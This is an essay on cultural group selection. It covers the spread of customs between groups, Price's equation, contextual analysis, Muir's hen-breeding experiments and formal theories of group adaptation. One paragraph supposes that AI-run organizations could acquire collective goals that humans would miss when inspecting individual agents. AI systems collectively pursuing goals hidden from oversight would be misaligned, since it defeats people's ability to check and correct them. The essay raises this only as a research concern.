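# Does Cultural Group Selection Produce Group Adaptations and Collective Agents?

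## How competition between groups spreads culture, and three claims about the result

Cultural group selection is the spread of socially learned traits because groups with those traits last longer than other groups, grow faster, attract members from them or are copied by them. The traits can be almost anything people learn from one another, such as a marriage rule, a way of drilling soldiers or a calendar for planting rice. The idea is meant to explain why people pay taxes, fight wars and keep markets going alongside thousands or millions of non-relatives, when most mammals cooperate only in small groups.

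Charles Darwin described the core of the idea in *The Descent of Man*. He noted that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over the other men of his tribe, but gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". Tribes with many loyal and brave members would defeat the others, and he called this natural selection. He seems not to have noticed that the tribes have to stay different for long enough. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, make this the central problem. If people keep moving between tribes and the differences disappear, competition can't favor one tribe's culture over another's.

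### Why neighbours differ in custom but hardly in genes

Suppose two farming villages face each other across a river, each with its own canal. In Eastbank, households take turns drawing water, and anyone who opens a sluice out of turn pays a fine. In Westbank, the households nearest the river take as much as they want, and in dry years the fields at the far end of the canal get very little. People from the two villages often marry each other.

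A woman who moves from Westbank to Eastbank brings her genes along and passes them on to her children. After some generations of such moves, the villages are genetically almost alike. She is less likely to keep her old water habits or pass them on, because she pays a fine the first time she opens the sluice early, and her children learn about turns from the whole village, not only from her. Culture here means information that people acquire by imitation or teaching. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) note that it passes from person to person over time and that people vary in what they learn, which gives it many of the properties of genetic inheritance. An important difference is that a newcomer can swap one custom for another within a few weeks.

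How much difference can survive the mixing? Boyd and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 groups of 100 people and two customs. Each custom paid better than the other wherever most of the group already followed it, much as taking turns pays off only if the neighbours take turns too. Half the groups started with one custom and half with the other. In each round everyone met a model, that is, a person to learn from, who came from another group one time in fifty. The learner then adopted the model's custom with probability

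½ [1 + β(w_m − w_f)]

where w_m is the model's payoff, w_f is the learner's own, and β sets how strongly people lean towards whatever pays better. With β at 0.01, outside contact wore the groups down until only about a fifth of the variation lay between them. With β at 0.5, about four fifths of it did.

The simulation was a reply to critics Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues, who had published models in which cultural transmission could make cooperation harder to evolve. According to Boyd and colleagues, this result follows from assuming that people's tendency to adopt customs with higher payoffs is weak compared with the mixing between groups. So the disagreement is mostly a factual one about how quickly people adopt customs that work. New practices often spread through a whole population in less than a generation, which favours the view that culture maintains differences between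 groups, at least for customs with an obvious payoff.

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath also measured cultural differences between groups directly. They used F_ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is zero when two groups have the same mix and one when they have nothing in common. For neighbouring populations, F_ST was roughly ten times as high for answers to the World Values Survey as for genes. However, surveys record what people profess, and a group becomes stronger or weaker through what its members do. Among the Mukogodo of Kenya, for example, parents say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

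### Four routes from one village to the next

Suppose now that Eastbank's rule really does produce bigger harvests. The rule could reach Westbank in several ways.

The most direct route is defeat. The villages fight over the river, Eastbank wins, and Westbank breaks up. Westbank's customs can disappear even if its people survive. *Model 11*, a lesson in Alex Mesoudi's online course on simulating cultural evolution, includes this milder outcome, where the losers disband and join the winners. Something like this happened in southern Sudan, where the better-organized Nuer expanded at the expense of the Dinka. They killed some Dinka, but many others became Nuer. Customs spread slowly this way. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinction in Papua New Guinea to estimate that a helpful custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region's groups.

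A group can spread its culture by growing, without any fighting. Eastbank feeds more children, runs out of land, and sends young families downstream to found a new village, where they dig the same kind of canal and take turns the same way they did at home. Westbank then makes up a smaller share of the valley's population, even if it hasn't changed.

People may also move between groups, as when the families at the dry end of Westbank's canal cross the river to Eastbank. In a laboratory experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, people readily left groups that had no means of punishing freeloaders and joined groups that did. If the newcomers adopt Eastbank's rule of taking turns, the rule gains followers, but if enough of them keep their old habits, the difference between the villages fades. For this reason, *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* treats newcomers' adoption of local ways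 as a condition for selection between groups.

Finally, Westbank can copy Eastbank. Its farmers see green fields across the water and set up water turns of their own. This is probably the fastest route. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson used a model of imitation to show that norms can spread quickly this way under plausible conditions. It is also the route where it is easiest to infer selection between groups when there is none. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, counts the copying of a successful group's custom as cultural group selection when the custom is a cause of the group's success. If Westbank copies Eastbank's hats as well as its water turns, the spread of the hats doesn't count, because they didn't contribute to Eastbank's success.

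Copying also works only on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives two examples from the gangs of fishermen who hold territories along the Maine coast. Neighbouring gangs can imitate a radio antenna because they can see it on the boat. They might never copy a good bookkeeping system, which they can't see, but it could still become common if gangs without it tended to fail.

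Whom people copy also matters. When Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues let players in economic games learn from each other, the players tended to imitate the top earners, who were often the most selfish, and cooperation fell. In Westbank the farmer with the best harvest is the one who takes the most water. His neighbours will learn to take as much water as they can if they look only at him, and will learn to take turns only if they compare the two villages.

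### A real case: the rice terraces of Bali

Bali has a real case similar to the two villages. Farmers there belong to subaks, associations of roughly 50 to 400 people whose land shares a source of water, and the subaks belong to larger networks centred on water temples. In *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017) examined each route to see whether it could have spread the system.

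Unlike the imaginary villages, the farmers face a trade-off between water shortages and pests. If everyone plants at once, demand for water peaks and the downstream fields may run short. If they stagger their planting, rats and insects can always move to another green field. Planting and leaving the land fallow together starves the pests, but it requires the upstream farmers to share water they could keep. Subaks enforce the sharing with fines, and in serious cases they can cut off a member's water or expel him.

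The evidence is stronger for some routes than for others. Genetic data suggest that people from crowded villages founded new settlements downstream, and they would have taken their rules along. The evidence for copying is a computer model by Stephen Lansing and James Kremer, in which each subak compares its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and adopts the planting schedule of whichever did best. Within as little as eight simulated years, the subaks settled into clusters that planted together, much like the real ones. Copying would therefore have been enough to produce the pattern, though the model doesn't show that it did. Brooks and colleagues found little evidence for migration, perhaps because land rights made it hard to move. Subaks compete but do not go to war. At least one has collapsed through poor leadership, and its particular rules disappeared.

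Much of this account is reconstruction, as Brooks and colleagues acknowledge, because the system is at least a thousand years old and early records are sparse. Some scholars think that kings and lords shaped it from above. If so, the groups that mattered were kingdoms, which did fight each other, and defeat would play a larger part in the explanation.

The evidence that the customs help is stronger, because Balinese farmers partly gave them up in the 1970s. The Indonesian government wanted to export rice and told farmers to ignore the traditional schedules and plant as often as they could. Yields rose for a few years, then pests and disease ruined much of the crop. The farmers have since largely gone back to the old system.

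### Herds of deer, and three claims

A custom can spread because it helps a group, but whether the group itself is adapted is a separate question. The standard way to draw this distinction comes from the biologist George Williams, who contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In a herd of fleet deer, every animal runs fast because slow deer got eaten and fast ones left offspring. The herd is hard to catch only because its members are. A fleet herd of deer would have group-level traits that evolved to protect the herd, such as sentinels or an order of flight. The two might look the same from a distance, but biologists have since developed calculations for telling them apart.

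With human groups it is easy to start with the deer and end with the herd. Somebody grants that Eastbank's customs are winning, goes on to say that the customs are there for Eastbank's benefit, and ends up talking about what Eastbank wants. Those are three claims:

1. Competition between groups spreads traits that help groups succeed.
2. Competition between groups produces group adaptations, meaning traits of a group that selection shaped for their contribution to the group's success.
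3. Competition between groups makes the group an agent, with goals that it holds and acts on as a group.

Which of the three claims is true will matter for firms and other organizations in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the decisions. If competition only spreads profitable practices among these organizations, people can inspect the practices one by one. But if it produces organizations with goals of their own, people could inspect every agent, find no problem, and still miss what the organization is pursuing.

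Richerson, Boyd, Henrich and colleagues defend the claim about spread. Boyd and colleagues rest it on three assumptions: that reputation and punishment can sustain almost any custom once it is common, that people change their customs fast enough to keep groups different despite mixing between them, and that competition then favours the customs that make a group more competitive. Researchers in this school also expect cultures to contain features that serve the group, such as language, the punishment of wrongdoers and religious ritual, so their view leans towards group adaptation. But the argument doesn't require groups to have goals, and Boyd has said explicitly that it predicts norms that people follow out of self-interest and that tend to benefit the group, rather than a population of altruists.

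The claim about spread still has to be checked case by case, since people can also arrive at a useful custom by arguing about it. In the 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey were wearing out their fishing grounds. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how they settled on a fair way of sharing the grounds after about ten years of trial and error, with no rival village involved.

Where competition did do the spreading, the other two claims may still be false. Suppose that every household in Eastbank lines its own stretch of ditch with clay, because a lined ditch saves that household days of repairs. The village loses less water, harvests more and founds daughter villages, until there are clay linings all along the river. Competition between villages spread them. Yet each household's convenience accounts for everything about how the linings are made, and the village's advantage is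 the sum of many private ones. These are fleet deer. (One could stretch the term "group adaptation" to cover the linings, on the ground that villages with them replaced villages without, but then it would add hardly anything to the claim about spread.)

The water turns are a better candidate. No household can have a schedule of turns by itself, and some of the details, such as a rule that the far fields go first in a dry year, might exist only because villages without them failed. To show this, we would need evidence that villages varied, succeeded or failed, and passed on their practices over many rounds, not just that one lucky rule worked once and was copied.

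Even then, Eastbank might have no goals as a group. It could have a highly refined schedule but no council, no shared view of the river and no way to decide on a plan. Each household could be keeping to its turn because the fine costs more than the extra water is worth. If the river began to shift its bed, all forty households would notice and worry about their own fields, but nobody would be working out what Eastbank should do.

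## Telling a group adaptation from a trait that happens to help the group

The clay linings and the water turns both help Eastbank, and both could spread along the river as the village does well. To tell them apart, we have to ask why each one spread. Williams made the same point about earthworms, which improve the soil they live in. The worm's gut evolved because it feeds the worm, and the better soil is a side effect. A flying fish survives because it falls back into the sea, but the fall isn't an adaptation either, since heavy fish never had to compete with weightless ones.

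Sober and Wilson think Williams was wrong about group selection, but they keep his idea of what an adaptation is. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, they define a group adaptation as a trait that evolved because there was group selection for it. Whether a trait qualifies therefore depends on its history. A custom that helps a village today is not a group adaptation if it spread for some other reason, and a custom that spread because it helped villages is still a group adaptation after it stops helping them.

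It also matters that the selection was *for* the trait. Sober's illustration, which Krupp retells in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024), is a toy box with small grey marbles, large white marbles and a divider with small holes. When the box is shaken, the grey marbles end up on the far side. The holes sort the marbles by size, which separates them by colour only because the small ones happen to be grey. Eastbank's hats would be like the marbles' colour if they spread only because they came with the water turns.

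A group adaptation requires group selection, but group selection isn't enough. Sober and Wilson imagine many groups, each with some altruists and some selfish members. Groups with more altruists do better, so there is group selection. But selfish members do better within each group, and if this effect is much stronger, the altruists die out. It would be absurd to call the resulting universal selfishness a group adaptation, because it evolved despite group selection.

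### Price's equation

The usual way to measure which effect is stronger comes from George Price, who published a general equation for evolutionary change in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972.

Give each individual i a trait value z_i, here 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and let w_i be the number of offspring that i leaves. The average trait value among the parents is z̄ and their average fitness is w̄. Among the offspring, each parent counts w_i times, so the new average is the mean of w_i z_i divided by w̄. Subtract the old average, multiply through by w̄, and what remains is a covariance, a measure of how far fitness and the trait go up and down together:

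w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i)

This assumes that offspring resemble their parents exactly. The full equation has another term, E(w_i Δz_i), for when they don't. With culture, a person's "offspring" can be anyone who learns from them, and the extra term may be large because learners make mistakes and change their minds. The examples below set this term to zero.

If the individuals live in groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

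w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W_k, Z_k) + E[Cov(w_jk, z_jk)]

Here W_k is the average fitness in group k and Z_k is its share of cooperators, while w_jk and z_jk are the fitness and trait value of member j of that group. The term with capital letters is the between-group part, which is positive when groups with more cooperators have more offspring per head. The other term is the within-group part, which compares members of the same group and then averages over the groups.

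Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and one with two. A non-cooperator has fitness 1 + x, where x is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator's fitness is 0.2 lower. In the group with eight cooperators, each cooperator leaves 1.6 offspring and each non-cooperator 1.8, for an average of 1.64. In the group with two, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2, for an average of 1.16. Mean fitness across both groups is 1.4.

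One group is 0.3 above the average share of cooperators and 0.24 above the average fitness, and the other is below both averages by the same amounts. The between-group part is therefore 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. Cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 0.2, and the variance of the trait inside a group, x(1 − x), is 0.16 in both groups, so the within-group part is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. The sum is 0.040. Dividing it by mean fitness gives a rise of about 0.029, which takes cooperators from 50% to 52.9% of the population.

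Within the two groups, their share fell from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%. Their share still rose overall because the group where they were the majority grew much faster.

If the groups instead start with cooperator shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and nothing else changes, their averages are 1.48 and 1.32, so the more cooperative group still does better. But the between-group part is only 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, while the within-group part is −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048, and cooperators fall to 47.1%. The gap between the groups' shares is a third of what it was, so the between-group part, which is proportional to the variance in those shares, is a ninth of what it was. This is why much of the argument about cultural group selection concerns whether neighbouring groups can stay different.

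Even from the more favourable start, with eight cooperators in one group and two in the other, cooperators eventually decline towards zero if the groups go on growing by the same rule. They first reach about 60% of the population, in the fifth generation, but selfish members gain on them inside both groups in every generation, and nothing restores the difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at the first few generations would wrongly conclude that group selection favoured cooperators in the long run.

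Sober and Wilson therefore judge the outcome against two benchmarks. The group optimum is what would evolve if there were only group selection, and the individual optimum is what would evolve if there were only individual selection. In the example these are universal cooperation and universal selfishness. If a population settles at or near universal cooperation, cooperation is a group adaptation. If it settles around half and half, the result is a compromise, and they leave open what to call it. (Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, uses a stricter test, on which selection within groups must be negligible.)

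A group adaptation doesn't have to involve sacrifice. If fines make taking turns no worse for a household than taking water out of turn, the followers' disadvantage of 0.2 in the numerical example disappears. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the within-group part is then zero, the between-group part is 0.09, and followers of the custom go from 50% to 56% in one generation. All of the change comes from differences between groups, though no household does worse than its neighbours by following the custom. The water turns may well be like this.

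### Where the equation miscounts

Price's equation has a well-known flaw in exactly the case that Williams warned about. Suppose that deer with a gene for fast legs have fitness 1.5 and all others have fitness 1, whichever herd they live in. One herd of ten has eight fast deer, and another herd of ten has two. The herds' average fitnesses are 1.4 and 1.1, so the between-group part of the change is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The within-group part is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.080. More than a third of the change therefore counts as selection between groups, although no deer's success depends on its herd. Anyone who relied on the equation would mistake Williams's fleet deer for something closer to a fleet herd.

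Sober and Wilson answer this objection by arguing that if a zebra's fitness depends only on its own speed, the herd isn't a group with respect to speed, and there is no group selection for speed to measure. The same herd might be a group with respect to another trait, such as giving alarm calls. Biologists have to decide what counts as a group one trait at a time, by asking whether members affect each other's fitness through that trait.

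That resolves the deer case, but not every similar one. If some of the water saved by a lined ditch reaches the neighbours' fields, Eastbank does count as a group with respect to clay linings. The between-group part then includes the neighbours' gain, but also much of the private convenience that led each household to line its ditch. Krupp objects more generally that even when individuals do interact, differences in group averages may be only by-products of what the individuals do, and the equation cannot separate out these by-products.

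### Contextual analysis

Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced a method that avoids the mistake about the deer. Contextual analysis predicts each individual's fitness from two things at once, the individual's own trait and the average trait of the group:

w_jk = α + β_own z_jk + β_group Z_k + ε_jk

Here α is a baseline and ε_jk is whatever the prediction misses. The coefficient β_own is the effect of an individual's own trait when the group's composition stays the same, and β_group is the effect of the group's composition when the individual's own trait stays the same. Put this into Price's equation and the change splits in a different way:

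w̄ Δz̄ = β_own Var(z_jk) + β_group Var(Z_k)

For the fast deer, β_own is 0.5 and β_group is zero. Once we know whether a deer is fast, knowing its herd adds nothing, so the group part disappears. For the cooperators, β_own is −0.2 and β_group is 1, so the group part remains and is slightly larger than before.

The method goes wrong in a different way when every group has a fixed size. Suppose each herd's pasture can feed exactly ten young. Fast deer still get more than their share, so a fast deer now has fitness 1 + 0.5(1 − x) and a slow one 1 − 0.5x, where x is the share of fast deer in the herd. Both herds raise ten young, but a deer of either kind does worse in a herd with more fast deer, so β_group is −0.5. This looks like group selection against fast legs, although both herds do equally well. Gardner gives a stranger example, involving defective livers. An animal with a bad liver does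 better if its companions have bad livers too, so on the contextual definition group selection favours bad livers, even though they do the group no good.

| Case | Price: between | Price: within | Contextual: group | Contextual: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, shares 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.072 | −0.032 | 0.090 | −0.050 |
| Cooperators, shares 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.008 | −0.048 | 0.010 | −0.050 |
| Fast deer, shares 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.125 |
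| Fast deer, herds of fixed size | 0 | 0.080 | −0.045 | 0.125 |

In every row the two methods give the same total, and so the same prediction about the trait. They differ in how much of the change they attribute to groups. The philosopher Samir Okasha favoured the contextual approach in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (2004). In another paper from the same year, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, he compared three ways of splitting the change and found none wholly satisfactory.

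A further problem, which Krupp takes from Okasha's later work, makes it doubtful that any formula of this kind could be enough. Okasha's example is about genes inside an organism, but the same problem can arise with villages. Suppose a fraction x of a village's households bargain hard. They take wealth from their neighbours, which changes a household's fitness by 0.5(1 − x) if it bargains hard and by −0.5x if it doesn't. They also get better prices from outside traders, and the whole village shares the proceeds, which adds 0.5x to every household's fitness. In total, hard bargainers have fitness 1.5 and all others have fitness 1 in every village, the same figures as for the fast deer. Contextual analysis again gives a group part of zero, but this time villages with more hard bargainers grow because of something that their members share.

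Since the figures are identical, no statistical method can separate the two cases. Krupp advises working out the causes first and choosing the statistics afterwards. The causal question is whether a trait affects the members' success directly or affects the success of something that carries them all, as a ship carries its crew. Sailors may do better or worse than one another on board, but they all depend on the ship getting home. To classify a village custom, researchers therefore have to find out how it works, because a table of which villages grew can't distinguish the two cases.

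### Muir's hens

A breeding experiment is useful here because the breeder controls selection, so we know the history. The animal breeder William Muir ran one with laying hens, reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996). Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, so egg producers commonly trim their beaks. In 1982 Muir began to breed from whole cages instead of from the best individual layers. He started with a line of White Leghorns, caged each family of hens with the same father together, and kept or rejected each family as a unit. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line in cages of one bird each.

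Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among the unselected hens, which had no cage mates to attack them. Annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, and this speed surprised Muir most.

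Why would choosing cages work so well? Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain it by giving each hen two heritable effects, one on her own performance (A_D) and one on the performance of each cage mate (A_S). In a cage of n birds, her total contribution is

A_D + (n − 1) A_S

Suppose a hen's genes add ten eggs a year to her own output but reduce each of her eleven cage mates' output by two. Her net effect on the cage is 10 − 22 = −12 eggs a year. A breeder who ranks individual hens will pick her, and the next generation will lay fewer eggs. A breeder who ranks cages is likely to reject hers. Ranking cages works best when cage mates are related, because sisters are likely to share a temperament. If they're unrelated, the breeder may reject a peaceful hen because of the bullies around her.

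Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a commercial line from the same stock as the group-selected hens. For about twenty years, breeders had selected individual hens in this line for their output in single-bird cages. Kept alone, these hens laid more than the group-selected hens. In cages of twelve, without beak trimming, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 20% of the group-selected hens and 54% of unselected hens.

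Whether the result is a group adaptation depends on which improvement we look at. Calmness passes Sober and Wilson's test, even though a breeder did the selecting. Muir kept or rejected whole families, so a hen gained nothing by outlaying her cage mates, and peaceful families replaced the others because their cages produced more eggs. But a gene that makes a hen lay well anywhere would also have raised her cage's total, and Muir's procedure seems to have spread that kind of gene too. Even in single-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid more than the unselected ones, and gentleness toward cage mates can't explain that difference. That part of the gain is not a group adaptation, just as a herd's speed is not one when it only reflects how fast each deer runs.

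Calmness, too, is an individual trait, but it can also be a group adaptation. The test is about why calmness spread, and an individual trait can spread because of what it does for groups. Ellen and colleagues treat a hen's effect on her cage mates as something she inherits and passes on, like her own laying rate. Calmness is not a group-level trait, the kind that only an organized group can have. A cage of calm hens has no sentinels, no division of labour, and nothing like the order of flight in Williams's fleet herd.

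Breeders can get a similar result without choosing groups. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders kept Japanese quail in cages of sixteen and selected individual birds for their weight. When cage mates were half-siblings, the response to selection was about ten times as large as when cages were filled at random, and fewer birds died (6.6% against 8.5%). Many biologists would call this kin selection. Gardner regards kin selection and group selection as two ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change. Price's equation would include a between-group part here too, because cages of relatives differ more from one another than random cages do.

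*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* applies this lesson to people, comparing scientists with hens whose output depends on their neighbours. It argues for evaluating the groups scientists work in rather than each scientist alone. But when Muir rejected a cage, even the worst bully in it left no descendants, however many eggs she had laid. Competition between human groups rarely cancels an individual's gains in this way. For example, a farmer in Eastbank who steals water at night keeps the extra harvest whether or not his village outgrows Westbank.

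## When a group can be treated as maximizing its own success

Muir kept or rejected each cage of hens as a unit, so a hen gained nothing by laying more eggs than her cage mates. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen worked out what follows when the members of a group are in a position like that, to learn when biologists may reason about a group as they do about an animal.

To explain why a bird lays four eggs, a biologist can work out which number leaves the bird with the most surviving young, without tracking genes. This shortcut works because selection tends to favour birds that lay that number. For social animals, biologists need a wider measure of success called inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, and gives more weight to closer relatives. Grafen showed under what assumptions the shortcut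 is sound for individuals, and he and Gardner then tried to do the same for groups.

### The group as maximizer

They used a device from economics called an optimization program. It has a strategy σ, a set S of possible strategies, and an objective function F that scores each strategy. A baker's strategy might be the number of loaves to bake, the set might be every number the oven can handle, and the objective might be the day's profit. The program is then

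max F(σ), over all σ in S

This describes a problem without implying that anyone has solved it. For example, there can be a best number of loaves for a baker to make even if the baker makes too few.

Gardner and Grafen put the group in the baker's place. Its strategy is its phenotype π, meaning everything observable about the group that affects how well it does, such as how it builds its nest or divides its work. The set P contains every phenotype the group could have, and the objective W is the group's expected reproductive success per member:

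max W(π), over all π in P

They chose this objective because earlier writers on superorganisms had assumed it, and they point out that one could choose another.

So far this is only a way of describing groups, and it would fit a herd of fast deer as well as a beehive. To justify it, Gardner and Grafen looked for links between the program and what selection does to genes. In their model, the members' genes together determine the group's phenotype, which determines the group's expected success. They left out mutation and biased inheritance, which tend to spoil adaptations, to give group adaptation the best possible chance.

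They then tested six correspondences in three kinds of population. In clonal groups, all members are genetically identical. In groups with complete repression of competition, members may differ genetically but all have the same expected success. In the general case, members may differ both genetically and in expected success. A group is "optimal" if no possible phenotype would give it greater success.

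| | Correspondence | Clonal groups | Repressed competition | General case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | If all groups are optimal, no gene should change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
| II | If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant is favoured | holds | holds | fails |
| III | If all groups fall short equally, no gene should change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
| IV | If all groups fall short equally, some rare new variant would be favoured | holds | fails | fails |
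| V | If groups differ in success, there is scope for selection, and each gene's expected change is its covariance with group success | holds | holds | fails |
| VI | If no gene should change and no rare new variant is favoured, all groups are optimal | holds | fails | fails |

Most of the table follows from the within-group part of Price's equation being zero, which leaves only the covariance between groups. The within-group part is zero in clonal groups because their members don't differ genetically, and under repression because members don't differ in expected success. If all groups do equally well, the covariance between groups is zero for every gene, which gives I and III. A new variant can't do better than groups that already do as well as possible, which gives II. V is the covariance between groups. VI follows from IV and V together, because V rules out groups that differ in success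 and IV rules out groups that all fall equally short.

A group cannot generally be treated as maximizing its own success, because a member can gain at its group's expense. In the last section's example, groups made up entirely of cooperators are optimal, and each member leaves 1.8 offspring. If one member of a group of ten stops cooperating, that member leaves 1.9. The noncooperating type then spreads, although every group was optimal when it appeared.

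Repression requires only that members have the same *expected* success, so a group in which a fair lottery picks one breeder and leaves the others sterile would qualify. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson had described a similar case in *Reviving the superorganism* in 1989, but they required members to end up with equal success, which excludes groups with sterile workers.

### A better nest that cannot evolve

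IV and VI fail under repression, even though nobody can gain by cheating, because a better group may need two new types at once. Suppose wasps nest in pairs and always split their brood equally. Every wasp is a generalist that does some guarding and some foraging, and each nest raises ten young. Two new types are possible, a guard that never leaves the nest and a forager that never guards it. A guard and a forager together raise twenty young, but any other pair that includes a specialist raises only nine.

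The first guard to appear will nest with a generalist and raise nine young, and so will the first forager. Neither type spreads, although nests twice as productive are possible, so IV fails. The population is stable but far from optimal, so VI fails too.

It hardly helps if both types appear at once. If each makes up 1% of the population and pairs form at random, a guard pairs with a forager one time in a hundred. The average specialist's nest then raises 9.11 young and the average generalist's 9.98. Specialists raise more young than generalists only when each type makes up more than about 7.7% of the population.

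Clones don't have this problem. A single variant could make a wasp guard if it emerges first and forage if it emerges second. If nest mates are genetically identical, both carry the variant, and their nest raises twenty young straight away. Animal bodies work similarly, since nearly all of an animal's cells inherit the same genes from a single fertilized egg but do different jobs.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group adaptation, formal Darwinism and contextual analysis*, doubt that this difference matters much in principle. Grafen's proof for individuals assumes that some genetic variant can produce any possible phenotype, even if this takes several mutations at once. One could likewise assume that several members of a group mutate together. They admit that this may be less plausible for groups. That seems right for the wasps, because a guard and a forager still have to find each other,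 while mutations in one body stay together during its lifetime.

### Identical fates and a common fate

Another difficulty is that, by Gardner and Grafen's standard, clonal groups of aphids that sit on the same plant and ignore one another would be as good a case for group adaptation as there could be. But if one group does better because its members are better at sucking sap, Williams would have called the group's success a side effect. Okasha and Paternotte distinguish the identical fates of such aphids from the common fate shared by members of a group with repressed competition.

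They also found that the ranking of clones above repressed groups depends on the meaning of "no gene should change in frequency". It could refer only to genes in which individuals currently differ, or to any gene in which they might differ. On the narrow reading, clones rank highest, and repressed groups can fail to satisfy V. Suppose that groups of four share their success equally, and that groups with two members of type A and two of type B do better than groups of four As or four Bs, which do equally well. The groups differ in success, as V requires, but if A and B are equally common, selection favors neither.

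On the broad reading, the ranking is reversed. Members of a clone can differ in expected success, for instance because some get more help than others. A gene that happened to mark the more successful members would then spread, so I and III can fail for clones. Under repression, all members have equal expected success, so no gene could mark out more successful ones. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the readings. But if one takes the broad reading and accepts their defence of IV, their proof shows that the correspondences all hold exactly when the members of each group have equal expected success. Gardner and Grafen had said only that the correspondences were unproven in other cases.

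Contextual analysis, which handled the case of the fast deer, can't directly distinguish the aphids' case from a real common fate, though Okasha and Paternotte hoped it could. When all members of a group are alike, an aphid's own trait always equals its group's average, so no regression can separate the effects of the two. Okasha and Paternotte also show that one can state the condition for the correspondences equally well using Price's equation or contextual analysis. This undercuts Gardner and Grafen's suggestion that their theorem favours Price's way of defining group selection.

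Their solution is to imagine changing one member's genes and ask whether its success would change relative to the others'. An aphid with better mouthparts would leave more young than its neighbours, so the aphids were equally successful before only because they were alike. A wasp that foraged better would still split the brood equally with its nest mate. Predicting the result of such an experiment requires knowing how the group works.

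### Queens and workers

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler wrote about superorganisms in 1911 to describe insect colonies with queens and workers, but Gardner and Grafen's model doesn't cover permanent castes. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend it to colonies where each insect's caste is fixed early in life. Each colony in their model has workers and one queen, who does all the reproducing. The colony's phenotype depends on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both.

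All six correspondences hold in all three versions. Because only one member reproduces, there can be no selection within the colony. But when the workers' genes matter, the queen has to be related to the workers. Otherwise a colony may thrive because of genes that only its workers carry, which are lost when the workers die. V still holds when the queen and workers are unrelated, but only because it correctly predicts no change. Even very low relatedness is enough for selection to act.

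Twyman and Gardner also change the test for IV by adding complete groups to the population, perhaps migrants from elsewhere, instead of rare individuals. They suggest that this could restore the full result for Gardner and Grafen's repressed groups. In the wasp example, adding a complete group would help only briefly. A guard and a forager that arrived together would raise twenty young, but if the young paired at random, nearly all would end up with generalists. The gain would last only if guards and foragers paired with each other again in the next generation.

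Few real colonies meet the model's conditions. Complete control of reproduction by a single queen is known only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and if they do so in the model, all six correspondences fail. Gardner and Grafen note that even sterile workers can be in conflict over the colony's ratio of males to females. They therefore treat the theorem as an idealization, useful where selection within the group is too weak to matter. They count honeybees among the good candidates for this treatment because the workers police one another.

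### Policing, and how much conflict to allow

Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Gardner and Grafen argue that this policing can't be an adaptation of the colony, even though it reduces conflict there. On their account, a group has adaptations of its own only once something has removed the competition inside it. Policing removes that competition, so it has to come first, and it is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it. Its origin needs another explanation, and for bees they suggest the interests of individual workers. A worker can be more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of other workers, so her own genes may benefit when she eats the other workers' eggs.

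Sober and Wilson reply that this confuses superorganisms with group selection. A superorganism may need policing, they argue, but group selection can operate without it. Suppose punishing cheats harms the punisher but benefits the whole group. Punishers then do worse than group members who leave punishing to others, so punishment can spread only because groups with punishers do better than groups without them. If nearly everyone ends up punishing, Sober and Wilson call punishment a group adaptation.

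The reply depends on a looser idea of group adaptation. In the tradition of *Reviving the superorganism*, groups can be more or less like organisms, depending on how strong selection between groups is compared with selection within them. Gardner and Grafen reject this scale. They think a response to group selection is not enough for group adaptation, because the parts of an adapted unit should all look designed for the same purpose. Sober and Wilson answer that within-group selection need not be zero, because altruism can become almost universal despite some selection against it.

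They also object that Gardner and Grafen apply a double standard. Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals are always adapted to maximize inclusive fitness, whatever the balance between levels of selection. On that view, altruism that evolved in clonal groups would be an individual adaptation as well as a group adaptation, even though there was no selection among individuals within the groups.

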